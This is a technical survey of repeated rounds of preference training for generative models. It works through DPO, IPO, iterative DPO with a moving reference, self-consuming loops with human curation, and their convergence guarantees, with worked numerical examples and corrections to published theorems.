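# Repeated rounds of preference training for generative models and their theoretical guarantees

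## How a round of preference training works and what a guarantee can promise

A generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, draws its outputs from a probability distribution. Preference training uses comparisons to change that distribution. The model generates two or more outputs for the same prompt, a person or an automatic judge picks the best one, and the developer retrains the model so that outputs like the preferred one become more probable. The developer can then repeat the process with new outputs from the retrained model and new comparisons.

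A round is one cycle of generating outputs, comparing them and retraining the model, and T is the number of rounds. Theorists treat the model as a policy π, a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. They want to know where the policy ends up after many rounds, how fast it gets there, and what must be true of the annotators, the data and the model for the answer to hold. Much of this depends on the details of a single round.

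### Sampling, comparison, update

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses the simplest version of a round. The developer draws a prompt at random and has the current policy independently generate two outputs for it. An annotator picks the better one. After n comparisons, the developer fits a new policy to them by minimising a loss function, and this new policy generates the outputs for the next round. Comparisons between the current policy's outputs are on-policy data, unlike comparisons gathered earlier from another model.

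Methods used in practice differ slightly from this. In *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) had their model write four responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model, a network that predicts which outputs people will like. They paired the best response with the worst, discarded the other two, and trained on these pairs together with the original human comparisons. One reason to ask annotators for comparisons rather than scores is that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

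### From choices to a target policy

To turn choices into a training signal, most of this work assumes that a hidden score lies behind them. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each output y a score r(y) and sets the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ at

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two options have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen. A lead of 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and a lead of 2 wins 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference in Elo points predicting who wins. Only differences matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The model is an idealisation because it rules out circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and implies that annotators almost never err when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues had to allow for more errors by assuming that raters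 answer at random 10% of the time.

Training the policy simply to produce whatever scores highest is risky, because the developer has only an estimate of the true scores. The estimate comes from a limited set of comparisons and is reliable only for outputs that resemble the ones in that set. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, demonstrated the problem by splitting their data in half, training a separate reward model on each half, and optimising a policy against one of the two. At first both reward models scored the policy about equally, but later the held-out model scored it lower than the other did.

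The standard objective therefore charges the policy for leaving a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before preference training:

maximise E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over outputs drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The KL weight β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference; some papers use its inverse, the update strength η = 1/β. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add that the penalty preserves variety by keeping the policy from settling on a single high-scoring answer.

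This objective has exactly one maximiser,

π⋆(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Every output keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, include a short proof, which amounts to rewriting the objective as

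E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π⋆).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it vanishes only when π equals π⋆.

The running example is a prompt with three possible outputs, to which the starting policy π_0 gives probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their scores are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1 and π_0 as the reference, the factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and the target probabilities are about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The probability of the best output more than triples, but the worst output still appears in more than a quarter of draws.

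### The DPO and IPO losses

With three outputs Z is easy to compute. With text it would take a sum over every possible response. The older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gets around this by fitting a reward model first and then searching for π⋆ by trial and error. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, dispenses with both steps. They solve the formula for π⋆ for the score instead,

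r(y) = β·log(π⋆(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z,

and substitute this into the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference between two scores enters there, so the awkward term β·log Z cancels. What remains is the probability of each human choice as a function of the policy alone. For a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β·log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β·log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ).

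The loss has the form of a logistic regression because the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic curve. Minimising it makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The update gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found a weakness in DPO. If annotators always prefer y to y′, the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce that probability of 1 only with an infinite gap in scores, so DPO drives the probability of y′ to zero, whatever the value of β. Small samples can produce the same effect even when real preferences are mixed. If people prefer y in 80% of cases, three comparisons will still all favour y about half the time. They argue that RLHF is less affected because in practice its reward model never fits the data that closely.

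Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the score with the probability of winning against outputs from some comparison policy μ:

maximise P(π ≻ μ) − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always keeps some hold, and the objective makes sense for general preferences, which need not come from any single score. The corresponding loss on a pair is

( log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) − 1/(2β) )².

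The squared loss gives the gap between the two log-ratios a finite target, 1/(2β), whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. If there are two outputs, and the reference and μ each give them equal probability, an output that always beats the other wins 3/4 of its comparisons against draws from μ, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The other output wins 1/4, and dividing the difference of 1/2 by β gives the target. IPO then gives the winner a probability of 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1, while DPO gives it 1 in both cases. The experiments in that paper involve at most four outputs, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not settle which loss trains better language models.

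### Where repetition leads

Preference training has involved repetition since it was first used with deep learning. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players while people compared clips of one or two seconds, and the reward model and the policy kept changing together. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead, results were poor. One Pong player avoided losing points but did not score any, so rallies went on indefinitely. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, applied the loop to language assistants in 2022. They gave crowdworkers new models roughly every week, mixed the new comparisons with the old and trained a new model each time. In a controlled test with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each, crowdworkers preferred the model whose data came partly from the later rounds. Xu and colleagues introduced iterative DPO at the end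 of 2023. Their model's win rate against OpenAI's Davinci-003, as judged by language models, rose from 50.2% after one round to 53.6% after two. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) provides an open recipe for such loops, in which a preference model built from public datasets replaces the human annotators.

The outcome of such a loop depends mainly on which policy serves as the reference after the first round. Suppose that every round is exact, with unlimited comparisons, Bradley–Terry preferences and perfect optimisation. If the reference stays at π_0, DPO returns π_0·exp(r/β)/Z in every round, whichever model generated the outputs, as long as that model gives every possible output some probability. In practice, a second round is useful because it estimates the same policy from better-placed samples.

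IPO's solution depends on μ, the distribution of comparison outputs, as well as on the reference. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) write the solution as the reference times the exponential of η times each output's win rate against μ. When the current model supplies the comparison outputs, μ changes every round, so the solution changes too, even if the reference is fixed.

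Many pipelines do replace the reference. According to *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a paper on merging models from successive rounds, iterative DPO typically uses the policy from one round as the reference for the next. Each exact round then multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r/β) once more, and after T rounds the policy is proportional to

π_0·exp(T·r/β).

T rounds give the same result as a single round with the KL weight cut to β/T. Each additional round therefore weakens the effective penalty, even though β stays the same, and in the limit all probability goes to the highest-scoring output. In the three-output case, that output has almost all the probability after five rounds.

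| Policy (β = 1) | Probabilities | Expected score | KL from π_0 | Penalised objective | KL from the fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy π_0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Fixed reference, any number of rounds | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Moving reference, five rounds | 0.000, 0.020, 0.980 | 1.98 | 2.18 | −0.20 | 0.97 |

Kim and colleagues regard the moving reference as a mistake for this reason and propose two repairs. The developer can either return to π_0 as the reference, or keep the moving reference and subtract what the policy has already learned, β·log(π/π_0), from the score, so that only the remaining difference drives the next update. In exact rounds, the two repairs are equivalent.

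*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes two intermediate schemes. A soft update shifts the reference a little towards the current policy at every training step, and a hard update replaces it outright after a set number of steps. In the paper's experiments, updating the reference worked better than leaving it fixed. Chen and colleagues model partial replacement as a geometric blend with weight α on the current policy and 1 − α on a fixed one. With DPO and exact rounds, the successive factors then add up to a finite total, and the policy converges to the fixed-reference target for a KL weight of β(1 − α). At α = 0.8, this target is the last row of the table. A moving reference is therefore risky if the developer leaves β unchanged and the number of rounds open, but it need not be harmful if they fix the number of rounds in advance and raise β to match. *TPMM-DPO*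 also points out that noise in one round's preferences enters the next reference and can grow from there, an effect that the assumption of exact rounds hides.

### What a theorem can promise

Whether the last row of the table counts as a success depends on what the theorem promises. If it promises higher expected reward, five rounds with a moving reference do very well, scoring 1.98 out of a possible 2. Kim and colleagues discuss one algorithm with such a guarantee, REBEL, which penalises departure from the previous round's policy. Its inventors proved that its expected reward approaches the maximum at a rate of 1/√T. The proof is sound, even though the same process collapses onto one output.

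Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable value, either for the final model or summed over all rounds. A regret figure means little unless the objective is specified. The policy in the last row has nearly zero regret on the bare score, but its regret on the penalised objective is 0.97, and it does worse on that objective than the untrained model. The same number appears in the final column because, by the identity in the proof above, regret on the penalised objective equals β times the KL divergence from π⋆. A guarantee of low regret on that objective is therefore also a guarantee of closeness to the target.

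Closeness to a target policy is the stricter demand, and Kim and colleagues prefer it because high reward can conceal a collapse. The choice of target then needs its own justification. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) calls it a tautology to prove that a method converges to the optimum of its own objective. The paper also identifies a dilemma in the penalty. A regulariser should fade as data accumulate, but if β goes to zero, the optimal policy becomes deterministic, which is undesirable in a language model, and if β stays positive, it holds back learning. The paper instead postulates an ideal language model and assumes that annotators prefer an output more often the more probable it is under that model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defends the usual objective because its optimal policy is random, as the behaviour of real generative models is. Both papers want a policy that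 keeps its variety, but they disagree about whether the penalty or the preferences themselves should determine how much. A bound on the distance to π⋆ therefore depends on the choice of β and π_0, which may be arbitrary. It also depends on the annotator. Kim and colleagues note that if the judge's preferences differ from those of the people the model serves, the learned preferences converge to the judge's.

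Without a single score there may be no best output, and π⋆ in its usual form is undefined. The natural substitute is a Nash policy, one that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Rafailov and colleagues mention it as the von Neumann winner, a term from earlier work on learning from comparisons. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) cites a 2024 result that minimising the IPO loss on on-policy data, where the policy's own outputs are compared with each other, is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium by self-play. The guarantee is relative, so a Nash policy's outputs may still be poor in absolute terms if every available output is poor.

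The weakest guarantee is stability, which means that from any starting point the loop settles at one policy and stays there. Chen and colleagues prove this for certain combinations of update strength, sampling and reference. Stability rules out endless oscillation but doesn't show that the final policy is good, since a loop that barely changed the model would also be stable.

A convergence theorem must also specify what converges, because some proofs cover only the average of all policies up to round T. When preferences are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, the individual policies can keep circling an equilibrium while their average approaches it. To use the average, a developer would have to store every model and pick one at random for each prompt. A developer who deploys only the latest model needs a guarantee about that model itself, called last-iterate convergence, which is harder to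 prove.

### Coverage and realizability

With limited data, two further assumptions come in. Coverage concerns the outputs in the comparisons. If the target policy would often produce an output that the sampling policy almost never generates, annotators seldom see it and its score remains a guess. *Beyond RLHF* defines the coverage coefficient C as the smallest number for which, whatever candidate policy one considers,

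(mean squared score error on the target's outputs) ≤ C × (mean squared score error on the sampled outputs).

A large C means poor coverage. C is at most the largest ratio between the target's probability for an output and the sampler's. In the three-output case that ratio is 0.34/0.1, or about 3.4, which is harmless. For an output that the target produces one time in ten and the sampler one time in a million, the ratio is 100,000. For a method close to DPO, the paper bounds the KL divergence between the target and the learned policy by a constant times C·log(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ is the permitted chance of failure and n is the number of comparisons. If C is ten times larger, the same bound requires ten times as many comparisons.

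Realizability is the assumption that the target is among the candidates. Kim and colleagues work mainly with policies of the form π_0(y)·exp(θ·φ(y)), up to normalisation, where φ(y) is a list of features of the output and training adjusts only the weights θ. If the second and third outputs of the example had identical features, every candidate would keep their probabilities in the original ratio of 3 to 1. The target makes them nearly equal, so no candidate could match it, however many comparisons were collected. The analysis still holds in such cases, but with an additional error term that more data will not remove.

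## Proofs for unlimited data: retraining on the outputs people choose

With unlimited comparisons and a model class that contains every distribution, coverage and realizability are mostly no longer obstacles. Each round becomes a formula that turns one distribution into the next, so theorists can analyze any number of rounds. In the simplest loop of this kind, people pick the outputs they like, and the developer trains the next model on those outputs as if they were ordinary data, without a preference loss.

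Such loops can arise without anyone planning them. The image generator Midjourney offers four images for each prompt, the user asks for a larger version of one, and only the enlarged images enter the public dataset JourneyDB. A model trained on that dataset learns from people's choices, although the dataset includes neither the rejected images nor any scores. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) work out what happens when this process is repeated many times. They leave out the prompt, so the model is a distribution p over outputs.

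### One round of curation

In round t the current model p_t independently generates K outputs, x_1 to x_K, and a user picks one of them. The probability of picking x_k follows the Luce rule,

e^(r(x_k)) / (e^(r(x_1)) + … + e^(r(x_K))),

which for K = 2 is the Bradley–Terry model. Choosing one output out of K and keeping it for training is called curation. The developer then fits the next model to the curated outputs by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the distribution that makes them as probable as possible. If the data are unlimited and any distribution is available, the best fit is the distribution of the curated outputs itself. The next model therefore reproduces exactly what users pick.

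To find that distribution, take a single output x. It can occupy any of the K positions, and by symmetry each position contributes the same amount. It appears in a given position with probability p_t(x), and it then has to beat K − 1 rivals that also come from p_t. Adding up the K positions gives

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)·H(x), with H(x) = E[ K·e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + e^(r(x_1)) + … + e^(r(x_{K−1}))) ],

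where the expectation runs over the rivals. An output gains probability if H(x) is above 1 and loses it otherwise. Since H cannot exceed K, no output can become more than K times as probable in one round. Ferbach and colleagues conclude that a small K acts as a regulariser.

When K is large, the average of e^r over the rivals settles at its mean under p_t, and the update becomes

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)·e^(r(x)) / E[e^r].

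After t rounds, the model's distribution is proportional to p_0·e^(t·r). The moving-reference loop with β = 1 produces the same policy, so t rounds of curation are equivalent to KL-regularised training from p_0 with β = 1/t. This is surprising because curation fits a model to chosen examples, while KL-regularised training maximises a score under a penalty.

In the running three-output example, one round raises the best output's probability more when K is larger. The probability rises from 0.10 to 0.16 with two-way choices and to 0.22 with four-way choices. With unlimited K it rises to 0.34, the same value that one exact round of DPO gives at β = 1.

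### Why the average rises and where it stops

The central lemma concerns the average of e^r. If r* is the highest score that the initial model can reach, then

E_{t+1}[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K)·Var_t[e^r] / e^(r*).

The more the outputs of a round differ in quality, the more the next round must gain. The proof starts from an exact expression. Writing w_i for e^(r(x_i)), the gain equals

(1/K)·E[ Σ_{i<j} (w_i − w_j)² / (w_1 + … + w_K) ].

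The lemma follows because each squared difference has an expected value of twice the variance, there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the denominator is at most K·e^(r*). The lemma is about e^r, which puts most weight on the highest scores, but the average of r also rises because H is larger for outputs with higher scores.

Suppose there are only two outputs, with e^r equal to 1 and 3, each starting with probability 0.5, and K = 2. The better output wins three quarters of its comparisons with the worse one, so its H is 2 × (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.25 and its probability rises to 0.625. The next two rounds raise it to 0.742 and 0.838. In the first round, the average of e^r rises by 0.25, from 2 to 2.25. The lemma guarantees a gain of only 0.167 because it replaces the denominator for a mixed pair, 1 + 3, with the largest possible one, 3 + 3.

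Ferbach and colleagues prove convergence with a counting argument. They first show that the total probability of outputs close to the top score never falls. As long as the average of e^r stays clearly below its maximum, e^(r*), the distribution must therefore contain both excellent outputs and worse ones. This keeps the variance of e^r above some fixed amount, so each such round raises the average by at least a fixed amount. Because the average cannot exceed e^(r*), only finitely many such rounds can occur. The average thus converges to e^(r*) and the variance to zero.

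The main theorem identifies the final distribution. Let p_* be the initial model restricted to its highest-scoring outputs and rescaled to sum to one. If the initial model gives those outputs a positive total probability, then KL(p_*‖p_t) goes to zero. H depends on an output only through its score, so curation multiplies the probabilities of equally scored outputs by the same factor and preserves their ratio. If the only two top-scoring outputs start with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, their probabilities approach 0.75 and 0.25.

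The theorem gives no rate. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, provide what is needed for one when the number of possible outputs is finite. If one output trails another by at least d, and all scores lie within a range of width D, its odds against the better output shrink in every round by a factor of at most

1 − (1 − e^(−d))·(K − 1) / (e^D + K − 1).

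With fixed preferences, the share of inferior outputs therefore falls geometrically toward zero, and it falls faster for larger K. For the two outputs above, the formula gives a factor of 5/6, which is cautious: the odds of the inferior output are actually multiplied by 0.6 in the first round and by almost exactly 0.5 in later rounds. With unlimited K, the factor is 1/3.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that an arbitrarily small change in the scores can completely change the limit. Two outputs with equal scores that start at 50/50 stay there forever, but if one scores 0.001 higher, its probability eventually approaches 1. At large K, however, that lead produces odds of only 2.7 to 1 after 1,000 rounds, so this sensitivity matters more for the limit than for any loop that developers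 run today.

### Adding reference data

Datasets scraped from the web will presumably go on containing real data as well as curated outputs. Suppose that a share s of each training set consists of curated outputs, and that the rest comes from a fixed distribution p_ref, which may be real data or the initial model. The update is then

p_{t+1} = (1 − s)·p_ref + s·p_t·H.

This already rules out total collapse, since no output can ever fall below 1 − s times its probability under the reference.

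Reference data stabilise a loop even without curation. Bertrand and colleagues had proved that a model retrained on a mixture of real data and its own unfiltered outputs stays near the best fit to the real data, but their proof requires those outputs to make up less than a third of the mixture. Ferbach and colleagues extend the result to any share, provided that the best model in the class is close enough to the data and that training starts near that model. With curation, a model at the best fit to the real data moves away from it, because users keep selecting the outputs they prefer.

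For that case they prove two results for loops that start from the reference. The average of e^r stays above its value under the reference by at least

s(1 − s)²·((K − 1)/K)·Var_ref[e^r] / e^(r*)

in every round after the start. And if s < 1/K, the model never drifts far from the reference:

KL(p_t‖p_ref) ≤ log((1 − s)/(1 − sK)).

To prove the second result, we use the fact that H is at most K. If no output is currently more than M times as probable as under p_ref, then none is more than (1 − s) + sKM times as probable after the next round. When M = (1 − s)/(1 − sK), this new bound equals M, so a loop that starts below that value stays below it.

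The condition is strict because, when people choose among four outputs, as on Midjourney, curated outputs must make up less than a quarter of the training data (s < 0.25). At s = 0.2, the bound allows some outputs to become four times as probable as in the reference, and the bound grows to infinity as s approaches 0.25.

Under the same condition, s < 1/K, Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop has exactly one resting point and approaches it from any starting model. A bound on the distance alone does not show this. Each round multiplies the total variation distance to the resting point (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) by at most sK. Their proof leaves open whether the loop converges for larger s when K is finite.

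There is some reason to think that the threshold comes from the method of proof. With unlimited K the condition s < 1/K cannot hold for any positive s, yet Zhao and colleagues prove convergence for every s below 1, as long as the reference gives the best outputs positive probability and the values of e^r stay above some positive minimum. They also find the limit explicitly, and Wei and colleagues derive the same formula:

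p(x) = (1 − s)·p_ref(x) / (1 − s·e^(r(x))/c),

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. As s goes to zero this becomes the reference, and as s goes to one it concentrates on the best outputs. The two-output example, with a 50/50 reference, shows how strongly the reference data hold the loop back:

| Probability of the better output | K = 2, curated only | Unlimited K, curated only | K = 2, s = 0.4 | Unlimited K, s = 0.5 |
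|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Round 1 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.550 | 0.625 |
| Round 2 | 0.742 | 0.900 | 0.570 | 0.667 |
| Round 3 | 0.838 | 0.964 | 0.577 | 0.679 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0.581 | 0.683 |

The general bounds are loose here. At K = 2 and s = 0.4, the KL bound is log 3, or about 1.10, while the KL divergence at the limit is 0.013. The average of e^r ends 0.16 above the reference, while the bound guarantees an increase of at least 0.024.

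### Image experiments

Ferbach and colleagues tested the predictions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and ships. In each round, their image generator produced 50,000 samples, a simulated user kept 2,500 of them based on scores from an image classifier, and the generator trained on those. When the score was five times the classifier's probability that an image showed a plane, the generator collapsed to planes within ten rounds.

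A second score, meant to be neutral between classes, rewarded any image that the classifier labelled with high confidence. The average score rose as predicted, but the class proportions became more unequal in every round because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Three independent runs gave similar curves. The generated images as a whole moved away from the real ones on a standard statistical measure, mostly because of the skewed proportions, while individual images did not seem to get worse. This is probably the most instructive of the experiments, since real users' tastes also correlate with things nobody meant to select for.

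When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly uniform and the average score rose and then levelled off. The theory does not clearly cover this run, because the curated share of 1/3 satisfies s < 1/K only for two-way choices, and keeping 2,500 of 50,000 samples suggests that each was chosen from 20. The toy experiments were also stable, although they mixed equal parts of real and curated data under two-way choices, which puts them exactly on the boundary. Stability thus seems to extend beyond the proven range.

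Wei and colleagues ran a similar experiment for 20 rounds with a simulated user whose tastes shifted slightly over time. Without real data, the share of planes rose from about 10% to over 95% when the user initially liked planes, and cats came to dominate when the user initially liked cats. With 90% real data, the class shares stayed close to equal in both cases. With half real data, four classes that the user did not favour each fell from 10% to between 5.9% and 7.7%, just above the 5% minimum implied by the mixing formula.

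The speed of collapse is harder to predict. Exact retraining at the setting Wei and colleagues used would raise the share of planes from 10% to about 94% in a single round, but they describe a progressive rise. Each of their rounds fine-tunes the generator for only 1,000 steps on 5,000 images, which is far from an exact fit.

### Iterated preference flow matching

The same update appears in a method with a different purpose. *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (2024) leaves the generator unchanged and trains a small additional module on pairs of rejected and preferred outputs. The module learns a direction at every point in the space of outputs, so that following these directions moves a rejected output to a preferred one. The developer then runs new outputs through the module to improve them. In the iterated version, annotators compare the improved outputs and the developer trains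 the module again.

If the module is exact, each iteration turns the distribution p into one proportional to

p(y)·E[P(y ≻ y′)],

where y′ comes from p. Under Bradley–Terry preferences this is p·H with K = 2, up to a constant factor, so the results of Ferbach and colleagues apply directly. The paper adds a useful characterisation of a single iteration: the new distribution maximises E[log P(y ≻ π_ref)] − KL(π‖π_ref), where P(y ≻ π_ref) is the chance that y beats a random output of the reference. The first term cannot exceed zero, so the penalty keeps its hold under one-sided preferences, as it does in IPO.

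However, the paper's convergence theorem needs correcting. It gives the limit of the iteration as a uniform distribution over the outputs that do best against the initial model. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, this holds only if those outputs start out equally probable, because the probabilities of equally good outputs grow by the same factor and so keep their initial proportions.

For general preferences, which the method is meant to allow, even the set of winners can be wrong. Suppose a weak output C starts with probability 0.8, and outputs A and B start with 0.1 each. A beats C 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and B beats A 90% of the time. A does best against the initial model because most of its opponents are C. Once C becomes rare, B is mostly compared with A, which it usually beats, so B takes over.

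The experiments are only partly relevant to the theorem. On handwritten digits, two iterations were enough for almost perfect agreement with the simulated annotator. On film reviews, where the aim was positive sentiment, five passes through the same module raised the average score from −0.36 to 2.75, compared with 2.02 for a model trained by reinforcement learning. Those passes used no newly collected preferences, so the result provides little evidence about repeated rounds.

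### Iterative DPO and momentum

Exact iterative DPO with a moving reference follows the large-K formula with a free choice of β, and two recent analyses describe its approach to the best output. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, prove that

KL(π⋆‖π_{k+1}) ≤ KL(π⋆‖π_k) − KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k),

so each round brings the policy closer to π⋆ by at least the size of the step it takes. They call this a contraction, although the inequality does not provide a fixed rate. (They do prove a geometric rate for a relative of DPO that imitates human-written answers.)

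Li and colleagues define π⋆ as the policy proportional to e^r, but their proof relies on π⋆ having the highest possible expected score, which that policy does not have. In the three-output example with β = 1, iterative DPO comes very close to the policy proportional to e^r after two rounds, with a KL divergence of 0.003, but then overshoots, and the divergence rises to 0.16 after the third round. The result holds if π⋆ instead puts all its probability on the best output, but the proof then shows steady progress towards collapse, consistent with the results above.

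He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, do give a rate. With unlimited data, the expected score after T rounds falls short of the maximum by an amount of order β/T. A short argument shows why. The policy after T rounds maximises the expected score with a KL weight of β/T, so it must do at least as well on that objective as a policy that always produces the best output. The shortfall is therefore at most

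(β/T)·log(1/π_0(best)).

In the three-output example, this allows a shortfall of up to 0.46 after five rounds, but the actual shortfall is 0.02. If the best output leads all others by a fixed margin, the distance to it shrinks exponentially in T.

The main proposal of He and colleagues is to speed the loop up with momentum, a standard technique in optimisation. After each round they push the policy further in the direction in which it has just moved:

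π_{t+1} ∝ π̂_{t+1}·(π̂_{t+1}/π̂_t)^α,

where π̂ is the policy that DPO returns and α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the push. This lowers the shortfall to the order of (1 − α)β/T. At α = 0.3, three rounds do the work of about 3.7 ordinary ones. With limited data the push also magnifies errors: the statistical part of their bound grows in proportion to 1/(β(1 − α)).

Apart from the coverage terms, α enters both parts of the bound only through the product β(1 − α). A developer who lowered β to β(1 − α) and used no momentum would get the same orders of magnitude. The theory thus shows that momentum speeds up iterative DPO at a given β, but not that it works better than tuning β.

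He and colleagues tried the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter language model, using an automatic judge to rank its answers. They measured the win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length. Ordinary iterative DPO reached 25.4%, 26.9% and 30.0% over three rounds, and the version with momentum reached 25.4%, 29.6% and 31.7%. The final lead of 1.8 points is small compared with how much the win rate varied with α. After the first momentum step, it was 28.2% at α = 0.3 but 24.4% at α = 0.4, with no clear trend across the values they tried. Answers also grew longer in every round under both methods, probably because the judge ranks long answers higher.

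### The shared assumptions

All the convergence results for preference loops in this section assume exact retraining, meaning that in every round the new model perfectly matches the distribution of preferred outputs or perfectly solves the DPO objective. Real training leaves errors that carry over into the next round. Only the momentum analysis here bounds such errors, and it still assumes that the model class contains every policy the loop passes through.

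The results that identify a final best output also assume that the score has a maximum and stays the same from round to round. Without a maximum, the model may never converge. For example, if the initial model is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score of a number is the number itself, each round of large-K curation raises the mean by 1 and leaves the shape unchanged. A bounded score is a reasonable assumption for images, because their pixel values lie within fixed limits. It is more doubtful that the score stays constant, since curators can change their minds or misreport what they like.

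Finally, the initial model must already be able to produce the good outputs. Curation multiplies probabilities, so an output with probability zero stays at zero. Without reference data, a model that has collapsed onto outputs of one quality, however poor, no longer changes under curation. With unlimited samples, any positive probability suffices, because a very rare but excellent output becomes more likely until it dominates. With a finite number of samples, such an output may never appear for users to choose. For example, an image that the model generates once in a million draws has a 95% chance of not appearing among 50,000 samples.

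## Proofs for several curators, dishonest curators and changing tastes

Repeated exact curation by a single honest chooser with fixed tastes eventually leaves only the outputs that chooser likes best. In practice, a company filters outputs before release, users with different tastes share some of what they receive, a few users may want to harm the product, and all users may grow to like what they see often. In each case, a round of curation still multiplies every output's probability by some factor, so one can test the published results by working out that factor.

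### A model owner and the public

In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a loop with two curators. The model's owner picks outputs from a pool according to a score r_O and trains the next model on them. The public then picks from the new model's outputs according to its own score r_P, and these picks join the dataset for the next round. Both curators choose by the Luce rule, both scores stay fixed, and retraining is exact.

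Let A_O and A_P be the sets of outputs that the owner and the public score highest. Three theorems show that the model converges to the outputs in A_O that the public scores highest. If A_O and A_P are identical, this is the whole set, and the model converges to it at an exponential rate. If they overlap without being identical, only the shared outputs remain. The rule also holds if they have nothing in common. In all three cases, the remaining outputs keep their initial proportions relative to one another.

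This rule is hard to derive from the loop as the paper defines it. The idealised update is p_{t+1} = p_t·H_O, where H_O is the curation factor for the owner's score. The public's picks enter the dataset, but the paper assumes that the owner's next pool still follows p_t, so the picks never affect the model. Taken literally, this is the loop with a single chooser, and the model ends up covering all of A_O, including outputs that the public dislikes. The paper leaves its proofs to an extended version, and its main text gives no other rule for the public's influence.

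The natural repair is to let the public's picks form the next pool, which gives p_{t+1} = p_t·H_O·H_P. With large pools, the model after t rounds is then proportional to

p_0·e^(t·(r_O + r_P)),

and the loop ends on the outputs with the highest sum of the two scores. If A_O and A_P overlap, these are exactly the shared favourites, because no other output reaches both maxima. The first two regimes therefore hold under this update.

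The third theorem does not hold. Suppose the owner gives outputs A, B and C the scores 1, 0.9 and 0, and the public gives them 0, 0.9 and 1. The theorem predicts that only A survives. But the summed scores are 1, 1.8 and 1, so B wins, and from an equal start it has 96% of the probability after five rounds. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the owner gains nothing by choosing first. The owner gets A only if r_O is multiplied by more than 9, which makes its choices more than nine times as sharp. An owner who exaggerates its scores tenfold therefore gets A instead of B, which undermines another of the paper's theorems, that neither side can gain by misreporting its preferences.

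With two-way choices, even the sum of the scores is not a reliable guide, because each curator's choices can at most double an output's probability in a round. Suppose the owner scores A 3 points above B and the public scores B 2 points above A, so A has the higher total score. If A is rare, the owner's choices multiply its probability by 1.91 and the public's by 0.24, so its probability falls to 0.45 times its previous value in every round. If B is rare, its probability falls to 0.17 times its previous value. Either output therefore persists once it is common enough, and the outcome depends on the starting model.

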